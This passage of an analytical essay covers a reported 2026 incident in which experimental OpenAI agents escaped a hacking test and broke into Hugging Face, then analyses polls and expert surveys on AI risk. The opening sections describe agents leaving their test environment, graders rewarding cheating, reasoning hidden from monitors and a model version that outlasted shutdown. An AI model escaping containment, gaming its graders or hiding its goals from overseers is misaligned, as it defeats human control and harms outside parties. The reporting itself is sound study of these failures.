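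Better monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is a generous test, since OpenAI improved the monitors after it knew what to look for. Such monitors also depend on models reasoning honestly in text, and researchers have found that the text does not always reflect a model's real goals (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had designed its training to make such concealment less likely.

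### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first stopped the ExploitGym tests and cut the research environment off from most of the internet. It then shut down the experimental model and locked its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in restricted storage. Since then it has required stronger isolation for risky work, and chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. If a monitor raises one of the most serious alarms, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also expanding training that rewards a model for stopping when it recognises that a task is broken.

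On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold at the end of the month. The company cited the break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, thought this far too little. He wanted governments to step in, and told Axios that people who want to stay in charge of their civilisation need more than "a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

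### What the headlines kept

The public story formed within a week of OpenAI's announcement, long before most of these details came out. Kellman and Bahr opened their Associated Press article by granting that James Cameron had warned us, and they compared the escape to the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* working out how to open a door. Both Cameron remarks they quoted predated the break-in. One reader commented "Literally the plot of terminator 2" under Hugging Face's disclosure, and another corrected this to the third film.

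Most headlines mentioned the AI, the break-in and OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) is an example. ABC7 Los Angeles' *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), a version of the Associated Press story, has a "rogue agent" in its headline and a caption that says OpenAI's system hacked another company "on its own". The phrase "on its own" is true in the sense that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had told them to hack and had made them less likely to refuse.

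The headlines left out the test, the weakened safeguards and the missing monitors. Their writers could not have known about all of these. OpenAI did not disclose the alert of 27 June until its report of 26 August. But it had disclosed the weakened safeguards on 21 July, and Kellman and Bahr, writing five days later, did not mention them, although they did describe the test environment and the stolen credentials. They blamed human recklessness in general terms, writing that the old films had imagined people driving technology forward for money or power, but they did not report what anyone at OpenAI had decided.

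Later headlines corrected the scale of the attack but, like many Skynet jokes, still left out the people whose decisions gave the machine its opportunity. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) replaced the one or two agents of earlier accounts with hundreds. Forlini's headline called the attack "rogue", but her article was more thorough. In it, she reported that OpenAI had not known about the attack for a week and that its monitoring had been inadequate. These few examples can't show how the press as a whole covered the story.

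Researchers and security experts disagreed about which part of the incident mattered more. Logan Graham, who leads the team at the AI company Anthropic that tests models for dangerous abilities, told his staff to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident". One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and perhaps the last one. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under American computer crime law. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, a program that a student released in 1988 and that spread across the early internet, because both were experiments that got out of the lab. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, took a milder view, saying he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies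 say*.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued over whether the weakened safeguards make the incident less alarming. Some thought that OpenAI had removed the safeguards and so learned little about whether they would work. Others replied that turning the filters off only simulates what a determined user might manage anyway. OpenAI's follow-up tests give the first group some support. When OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software that surround them in its public products, their tendency to break into outside systems during the test could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about ChatGPT but less so about AI companies, which will keep testing models without those protections because they need to know what the models can do.

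### Whether takeover and careless delegation are one problem

Some researchers think the Skynet story and ordinary carelessness are connected, although the usual complaint is that the story distracts people from carelessness. An AI model can affect only what it can reach, such as accounts, networks, money and people who follow its advice. People grant most of that access themselves, a little at a time and usually for good reasons. If they do this for long enough, they may become unable to take it back.

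Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed a version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which gives ordinary people some influence over both. If AI systems do more and more of the work, institutions will need people less and may stop serving them. No AI system has to plan a takeover for this to happen. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh similarly distinguishes decisive risk, in which one sudden event such as a takeover causes the catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it can no longer survive a shock it would once have withstood.

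Both arguments go beyond people failing to check. In Kulveit's scenario, people would lose influence even if each system did its job well and someone who checked every output found nothing wrong. This makes the problem broader than unsafe delegation as defined earlier, because delegations that are each safe can still add up to a loss of control.

There is a good argument that takeover and delegation are separate problems. A sufficiently capable system might not wait for people to grant it access. It could find a flaw, steal a password or deceive someone, so careful delegation would not be enough to stop it. Most failures of delegation, such as a wrong formula in a payroll spreadsheet, don't involve a system trying to gain access. The two problems need different safeguards, and neither checking the spreadsheet nor perfecting the test environment that contains a dangerous agent can replace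 the other.

The break-in supports the first half of this reply. OpenAI never granted the agents internet access, a message board or control of its research cluster, and Hugging Face had granted them nothing. However careful Hugging Face had been about its own use of AI, the agents would still have attacked it. Ordinary computer security would have protected it, including users not leaving their credentials in public.

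But people had given the agents a connection to the package service, a shared login and a great deal of time, and nobody was reading their reasoning. One Astral Codex Ten reader suggested copying the necessary packages into the test environment and then disconnecting it from the internet altogether. That would have closed the route the agents took, though a capable agent might have found another. The escape was therefore largely a failure of delegation by OpenAI, although Hugging Face experienced it as an attack by an outsider.

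The strongest evidence that the problems are connected comes from the training. OpenAI's automated graders gave high scores to agents that had cheated, because they looked at the result and missed how the agent had obtained it. Someone who accepts a spreadsheet because the total looks right makes much the same mistake, though it produces only one wrong total. The graders' mistake may have helped teach a model to break into things when it got stuck. So accepting work without checking it can make an AI system more dangerous, at least while the system is still learning from the approval it gets.

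One incident can't show how often failures of delegation involve an agent that gets out of control. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases make it harder to dismiss the break-in as a freak event. But nobody has a comparable count of the ordinary mistakes that people failed to check, which are surely far more numerous.

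The break-in also does not test the slower scenarios. It lasted days, the agents broke rules that their developers had set, and people noticed and objected. Kulveit's scenario involves no break-in. Kasirzadeh's account fits a little better, because leaked passwords, undiscovered software flaws and an alert that staff misjudged were small weaknesses that did harm only in combination. However, Hugging Face recovered, so the damage was not lasting.

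The incident bears on the belief of some experts in Field's survey that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. On 27 June OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run but saw no need to. When they later decided to shut down the experimental models, they had to find them all. They reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work with that family of models, but on 29 July they found one more version still in use.

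## What the polls of 2026 say people fear

Pollsters questioned Americans about AI throughout 2026, and by September several were asking directly whether it might destroy humanity. Most people said this worried them. But when a pollster made people choose between dangers, AI takeover did not come first. None of the main polls seems to have asked whether people worry about trusting AI too much. These polls covered only the United States, and people elsewhere may feel differently. A University College London survey covered more than 90 countries, but its respondents were AI researchers.

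### Questions that name the danger

The clearest sign of alarm is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) quotes the question: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Seventy-three percent of Americans were very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent), and only 11 percent were not concerned at all.

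Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten human survival. That is fair if the risk can be tiny. The words "could potentially" cover even a remote chance, and a person may be somewhat concerned about such a chance without expecting extinction.

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent moderate. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe their warnings, while 26 percent took the warnings as marketing. These answers suggest that the public does not treat the whole subject as a joke.

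The 17 percent who expect extinction may be too high a figure, though, if Public First used an online panel that anyone can join. Roser compared only surveys that recruit people at random, because polls of open panels sometimes produce wild results. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 percent agreed.

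Neither Quinnipiac nor Politico specified how AI would destroy anyone. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from 18 September, came closer to takeover risk. Most Americans told CBS that they worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though this was not the most common worry in the poll. In a CNN poll that month, nearly nine in ten people were more concerned than excited about AI possibly surpassing human intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY*. That question was broader, since someone could give the same answer out of fear for their job.

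Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting the country's workers. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, brought up *The Terminator* and its killer robots and said that people relate to the film, but his own greatest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

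### One poll, two rankings

In its September poll, Quinnipiac also asked respondents whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it. Fifty-two percent chose people and 33 percent chose agents. Two percent volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12 percent gave no opinion.

So a writer could use the same poll to show either that Americans are terrified of AI, by citing the 73 percent, or that rogue AI is a minority concern, by citing the 33 percent. Quinnipiac University Poll put the 73 percent in the headline of its press release and left the comparison for the text, where Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, stressed that Americans are much more worried about human misuse.

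The figures don't conflict, because people can be concerned about both dangers and still consider one worse. Since 73 percent of Americans were concerned about survival and only 33 percent chose agents, at least 40 percent were concerned about survival but didn't choose agents. At least 25 percent were concerned about survival and chose human misuse, because the 73 percent and the 52 percent who chose misuse add up to 125 percent.

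The two questions also cover different things. A terrorist could threaten human survival by using AI to design a virus, and someone who fears this would answer "very concerned" to the first question and "people" to the second. The 73 percent therefore includes people who may not fear a takeover.

Only a third of Americans put autonomous agents first in the forced choice, even though the question offered just one alternative. This contradicts the common claim that people think of AI risk *mainly* as takeover risk. The forced choice is better evidence than the share of people who are concerned about takeover, because even a large share can't show how people rank that risk against others.

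The forced-choice question also has a gap, because "used by humans to do harm" sounds deliberate. Someone who mainly worries that an accountant will trust a wrong formula would have to pick an answer that doesn't fit or decline to pick one, so the poll can't measure how many people have this worry.

Nor can a single poll test the distraction hypothesis. That takes an experiment in which some people read about extinction and others don't.

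### Lists, middle answers and open questions

Other polls asked about ordinary harms, not takeover. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted in February and published in June. Seventy-one percent expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. Forty percent expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, while 16 percent expected a positive one. In an April Fox News poll of voters, 63 percent said AI hurts privacy and 56 percent said it hurts job creation (Balara, 2026).

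These numbers show that worry about everyday harms is widespread. They can't show whether people worry more about these harms than about takeover, because takeover wasn't on the list. Polls that cover only extinction can't show whether people worry about it more than about everyday harms.

Whether a poll offers a middle answer also affects its results. Pew regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In late June, 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited and 37 percent chose the middle answer. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, without offering a middle answer, and 34 percent chose more good. The questions differ in other ways, but without a middle answer, many people who would have chosen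 "equally" have to pick a side. Roser found that negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys he compared, so the wording changed the size of the gap but not its direction.

People give the least cinematic answers when pollsters ask open-ended questions. In August 2025 the polling firm Civiqs found that two-thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe. When people explained in their own words why AI is unsafe, the main reason they gave was that it produces inaccurate output (*Public Perceptions of AI*, 2025). Many of them were evidently thinking of chatbots' wrong answers, which do harm only if someone relies on them.

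Open questions are also biased, because people tend to answer with whatever comes to mind first. For someone who uses a chatbot every week, that may well be the chatbot's latest mistake. If Tversky and Kahneman were right about availability, the same question might have drawn more answers about rogue agents in the week of "Skynet Day".

### What the July break-in changed

Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after the agents broke into Hugging Face. In March it telephoned 1,397 adults for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, 53 percent did, according to a report with the same title. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the drop probably means nothing, but expectations of harm certainly did not surge after the break-in.

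The big change came in the year before the break-in, when the share who expected more harm than good rose by 11 points from 44 percent in April 2025. Gallup (2026) also found, in a survey run with Bentley University in May, that Americans had cooled towards AI after two years of improving attitudes, and that young adults had cooled the most. That survey took place before OpenAI's agents had attacked anyone.

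Sixty-three percent of Americans told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly, and 64 percent told the Associated Press and NORC in October that it was developing too fast. The comparison is rough because Pew reported 16 percent as unsure, while nearly everyone in the October poll took a position.

The break-in may still have changed how much people fear a takeover. Quinnipiac's repeated question was about day-to-day life, which an attack on Hugging Face barely affects for most people. The March report includes a question about concern over AI in general, which 80 percent of people shared, but none about human survival. Without a figure from before July, nobody can tell whether 73 percent was an increase. Even if it was, the break-in would be only one possible cause. By mid-September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly called for slower development, and Quinnipiac mentions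 recent warnings about rogue agents as background to its poll.

One longer series does cover extinction, and its main finding is a political split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals and was 44 percent among conservatives. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a similar split over whether AI will act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats confident of this fell from 56 to 44 percent, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 percent. Overall confidence stayed at about 46 percent, even though the August figures came only weeks after the break-in.

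Liberals and conservatives could watch the same films and read about the same break-in, so neither the films nor the break-in can easily explain why only one group grew more worried. Party politics is a likelier cause, since President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction and opposed slowing AI down. People who attribute the public's fears to *The Terminator* tend to overlook the role of party politics.

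### Whether anyone asked about over-trust

None of the main polls of 2026 appears to have included a question that measures worry about over-trust, such as "How concerned are you that people act on AI answers without checking them?" Several included questions on related subjects, and the answers suggest that people are wary of AI but use it anyway.

In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked how often people can trust information from AI. Forty-nine percent said only some of the time, and 27 percent said hardly ever. Yet 51 percent had used AI to research a topic they were curious about, and 20 percent had used it for medical advice. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contradiction between use and trust "striking".

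It need not be a contradiction, because a person can sensibly use a source that is often wrong if they check what matters. Whether this is safe depends on how often people check, which Quinnipiac did not ask. Surveys of how people use AI at work come closer to measuring this. Low trust also doesn't prove that people are careful, as the students at Skitka's flight simulator showed.

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who used AI for research rose from 37 to 51 percent, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows that trust hardly changed over the same period, with 22 percent trusting AI's information most or almost all of the time at the start and 21 percent at the end. Neither the rise in use nor the rise in pessimism seems to have had much to do with how reliable people thought AI's answers were.

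When pollsters ask which tasks people would hand over to AI, the answers look prudent. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* found that Americans were comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, but less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis. Someone who considered how badly a mistake could hurt them would draw roughly the same line.

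People also like the idea of a human check. Quinnipiac asked them to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a person at reading medical scans. Eighty-one percent still wanted both the AI and a person, 14 percent wanted only the person and 3 percent wanted only the AI. But the question was hypothetical, and patients can want a doctor's second opinion without doing any work themselves, whereas checking a chatbot's answer at home takes time.

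Some poll results suggest that people see over-trust as a problem for others. In the March poll, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Fifty-six percent were confident they could tell a real video from an AI-generated one, while 28 percent admitted sharing a video they later learned was AI-generated. In Pew's February survey, 28 percent of adults thought using chatbots makes them better informed, and only 5 percent thought it makes them less informed. About half of adults use chatbots, so roughly one user in ten thinks chatbots make them less informed.

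The users may be right about themselves, because chatbots are often accurate and a person who reads more because of them may end up better informed despite some errors. But self-reports are a weak measure of mistakes people don't know they made.

The polls offer no direct evidence for the second half of the common claim, that people neglect over-trust, because pollsters didn't ask about it. They offer some indirect evidence against it, since most people distrust AI's answers. The missing question may suggest that pollsters find extinction more interesting than everyday risks such as unchecked spreadsheets.

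### What 960 people thought could go wrong

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025 for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026). They gave each participant one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, rather than asking how worried people were. They based many of the scenarios on real incidents and wrote them to represent twelve types of failure.

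About half the participants read only about a task, such as asking Waso for recipes to cook for a friend with a nut allergy, and wrote down what they thought might go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong, such as Waso suggesting a recipe with a cereal that contains nuts, and rated how likely something similar was in real life.

People readily thought of bad output. Asked what might go wrong, 27.8 percent described poor or unsatisfactory answers and 26.7 percent described hallucinations, which are statements that an AI system makes up. They rarely mentioned malicious use or failures that happen before a chatbot reaches its users, such as developers collecting data improperly or failing to explain what a system can't do. Li and colleagues suggest that people notice the failures they run into themselves. Users can see a made-up answer, for example, but not where the training data came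 from.

A few participants had missed even the visible failures. One described AI as "non biased and fact based". Entirely positive answers made up 54.8 percent of those about AI's capabilities.

The researchers classed the scenarios closest to unsafe delegation as improper use. In one, a lawyer copies Waso's output into court filings without checking it. In another, a poetry teacher has Waso write feedback on students' poems and sends it to them unread. The researchers grouped these with other failures in how people use AI, including malicious use and students secretly having a chatbot write their essays. Participants generally thought this group was more likely to occur in real life than the other failures. Everyone who read about the student essays rated that scenario very likely, but only one person gave that rating to a scenario in which Waso replied with gibberish. The general finding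 is for the whole group, so it doesn't show whether participants thought the careless lawyer was as likely as the cheating student.

People find accounts of someone misusing AI believable, but when they have to think of a failure themselves, they tend to think of a bad answer. Participants were less likely to bring up a person acting on that answer, even though the harm can depend on both. A made-up legal case, for example, harms a client only if a lawyer files it.

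The design may have exaggerated this. Most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves using Waso, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may not like to see themselves as the cause of the harm. Some participants did mention over-reliance unprompted. It was not on the researchers' original list of failures, so they added a category for it after reading the answers.

Nearly half of participants said governments and regulators should fix these problems, and nearly half named AI companies. Only 11.6 percent named users, usually saying that users should think about when to use AI and verify its output. Participants may have overlooked what users can do, but they could also have had a reasonable view about who has the power to fix the problems.

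One participant in the nut allergy scenario showed the kind of judgment that safe delegation requires. They had asked AI for recipes before but would not do so for a friend with an allergy, because it makes mistakes and the result "could be life and death". Participants overall rated physical harm as less likely than other kinds. Li and colleagues think this may reflect how often such harm really happens, and that people may also be more careful when they could hurt someone.

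None of the 24 scenarios involved an AI takeover, but participants who feared one could have said so earlier, when the researchers asked them to explain their opinion of AI's impact. The most common complaints were job losses (12.8 percent), environmental damage (11.6 percent) and the loss of creativity or critical thinking (10.4 percent). The last is close to a worry about over-trust, since people who stop thinking for themselves are less likely to catch an error.

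The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and answered an advertisement about generative AI, so they were not typical Americans. Ninety-three percent used at least one AI tool, and more than half of those users considered themselves proficient. People who avoid AI may imagine it as more frightening. But people who don't use AI can't trust it too much, so this group was suitable for learning what users overlook.

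### What worries the experts

Experts' worries are not very different from the public's, which suggests that the public does not have its priorities wrong. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team read and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent). Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, the category for advanced AI getting out of control and causing catastrophic or irreversible harm.

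Karanam concludes from this that researchers are not concerned about the existential threat. That goes too far, for the same reason that Quinnipiac's 33 percent doesn't negate its 73 percent. The researchers named what worried them *most*. Someone who answered "misinformation" may also worry about extinction, and the survey had no question that would show it. If Quinnipiac had asked the American public the same open question, just as small a share might have named takeover.

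Few people named over-trust either. Overuse worried 3.3 percent, and uncritical use, meaning blind trust or carelessness, worried 3.0 percent, so the two together reach at most 6.3 percent. Takeover and related fears reach at most 7.4 percent, counting the 4.0 percent who worried about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control. The true totals may be lower because an answer could fall under more than one heading. The headings also overlap in meaning. One answer under alignment and control was about people making high-stakes decisions with AI without knowing whether it is aligned, which is as much a fear of unsafe delegation as of a takeover.

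By this measure, researchers who build AI systems name over-trust about as rarely as extinction, so if the public neglects over-trust, these experts do too. A slightly larger share of them, 5.4 percent, worried most about non-experts misunderstanding AI.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

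The experts rated the severity of the risks they knew best from 1 to 5, where 5 meant a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average, 3.49. Dangerous capabilities include deception and self-replication, which could do harm whether a person misuses them or a system pursues its own goals. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th of the 24 risks.

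Then all the experts, whatever their specialty, picked the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8 percent), ahead of concentration of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). This time over-reliance came eighth.

A gap of twelve places is large for one risk in one study. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may be struck by risks outside their own field, which would make the eighth place an overreaction by people who know less about over-reliance. They also suggest that experts may care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture, in which case the 20th place would be an artefact of the scale. Experts may also have picked over-reliance because they see it every day. A harm can be very common without coming close to killing a million people, so an expert who has watched colleagues paste in unchecked answers might reasonably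 call it a top concern but not a catastrophe.

Although over-reliance ranked 20th of the 24 risks, the experts did not consider it trivial. They gave every risk on the list at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies take sensible precautions. These figures are averages of personal judgments, and the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe is low enough that many moderate losses could add up to it. The experts also rated health care as highly vulnerable to over-reliance, because a mistake there can injure someone immediately.

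The experts' first choice is closer to the public's than is commonly claimed. Most of the risk they saw in weapons and cyberattacks comes from people who use AI to do harm, which 52 percent of Americans also chose over autonomous agents. Where the two groups can be compared, both seem to fear people misusing AI more than AI acting on its own.

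## An experiment on whether talk of extinction hides present harms

In 2024 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran an experiment with 10,800 people to test whether talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Headlines about extinction made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them take present harms less seriously. However, many who believe in the distraction blame companies and governments for it, and a survey of readers can't settle whether that blame is deserved.

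### Who is supposed to gain

The best-known statement of the hypothesis was a response to an open letter. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of language models. Four of that paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The summary in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, attributes the real harms to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. The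 four wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Mitchell, who worked at Hugging Face, also said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's narrative benefited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors included Elon Musk's foundation. She called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

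That June, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, summarise the editorial's two complaints. The first is that doomsday talk encourages countries to race to build AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The second is that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of what the risks are.

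Bender and Alex Hanna, the director of research at DAIR, made a similar accusation in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They wrote that corporate AI labs publish pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The real harms they list include wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care. They also mention harm from "delegating authority to automated systems", which is close to unsafe delegation.

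Others think fear helps sell the product. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) describes a story OpenAI published about GPT-4 that left out the prompts and interventions of the people involved. The writer suggests that a company might make its product sound scarier than it is because frightening stories are the best advertising.

The worry that talk of extinction hides present harms is older than ChatGPT. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one scholar said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. The argument continued after the July 2026 break-in. On 10 September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant attention to end-of-the-world fantasies had made the situation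 worse. Four days later, Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, dismissed the predictions of people who work in AI, while Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers to be afraid and regulate aggressively.

These critics combine a claim about motives with a claim about effects. A company may well gain from frightening stories even if nobody who reads them becomes less concerned about discrimination, and even sincere warnings could distract people. Hoes and Gilardi tested only the effect on readers.

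### Three studies of headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, the paid-survey site that Li and colleagues also used, and nobody could take part twice. The researchers balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. They also preregistered their hypotheses, recording them in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

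Each study had four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about its immediate risks to society, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

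Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI, including catastrophes, immediate harms and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this "capability" question might mix up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study included all three questions.

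Because the experiment assigns headlines at random, the groups should start out alike on average in their politics, their experience of AI and the films they have seen. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the headlines are the likely cause.

The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The adjusted P-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should be lower than the control group's.

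| Outcome rated | Question | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Catastrophe | Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Catastrophe | Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate harm | Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate harm | Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harm | Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
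| Immediate harm | Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harm | Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm | Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harm | Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines raised the perceived capability of AI to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven changes for immediate harms were also increases, including the only statistically significant one. In the first study, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm.

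The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Relative to the length of the scale, it is about as large as the first study's increase for immediate harms. In the larger third study, the rating rose slightly. Judging by the published figures, the extinction headlines in that study are unlikely to have lowered any ten-point rating of immediate harms by more than about 0.2 points.

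The gap between the two impact results is larger than chance alone would usually produce. The second study included Britons, and its participants each rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third study rated all of them. Either difference might help explain the gap. The experiments therefore provide at most one borderline result in favor of the hypothesis, and a larger study did not repeat it.

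Participants also rated immediate harms above catastrophe for both capability and likelihood, even after reading about extinction. Takeover did not come first in the forced-choice questions of the 2026 polls either. Strangely, participants rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate ones, although human extinction would be far worse than biased software. Some may have been reluctant to give a high score to something they considered far-fetched, even though they were asked to suppose that it had happened. If so, the impact question is a doubtful measure, which weakens both the borderline result and the evidence against it.

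### What the experiment leaves out

The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, on the forum LessWrong, soon cited the result as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The essay adds that Hoes had called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, so any bias on her part probably ran against this finding. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

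Her caution is justified, because each participant read five headlines in one sitting, and the experiment can't show what years of such headlines do. Most participants had presumably heard before that AI might cause extinction, so even the control group had already been exposed to the idea. Earlier coverage had evidently not persuaded the average participant that catastrophe was more likely than present harms, but it might already have lowered their concern about those harms.

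A subtler problem is that asking participants about present harms reminded them all of those harms. Someone who reads an article about extinction in daily life usually gets no such reminder. They may think less about discrimination that day but still rate it as a serious problem if a pollster asks. An open question about what worries people most, asked right after they read the headlines, would come closer to testing for this distraction.

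Ratings also let people call everything serious, even though attention and money are limited. The first two studies included rankings, which force people to set priorities, and the first asked about signing a petition for responsible AI development. But for the distraction hypothesis, the main article reports only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. These are judgments about the world and don't directly measure how worried people are, let alone what they would do about it.

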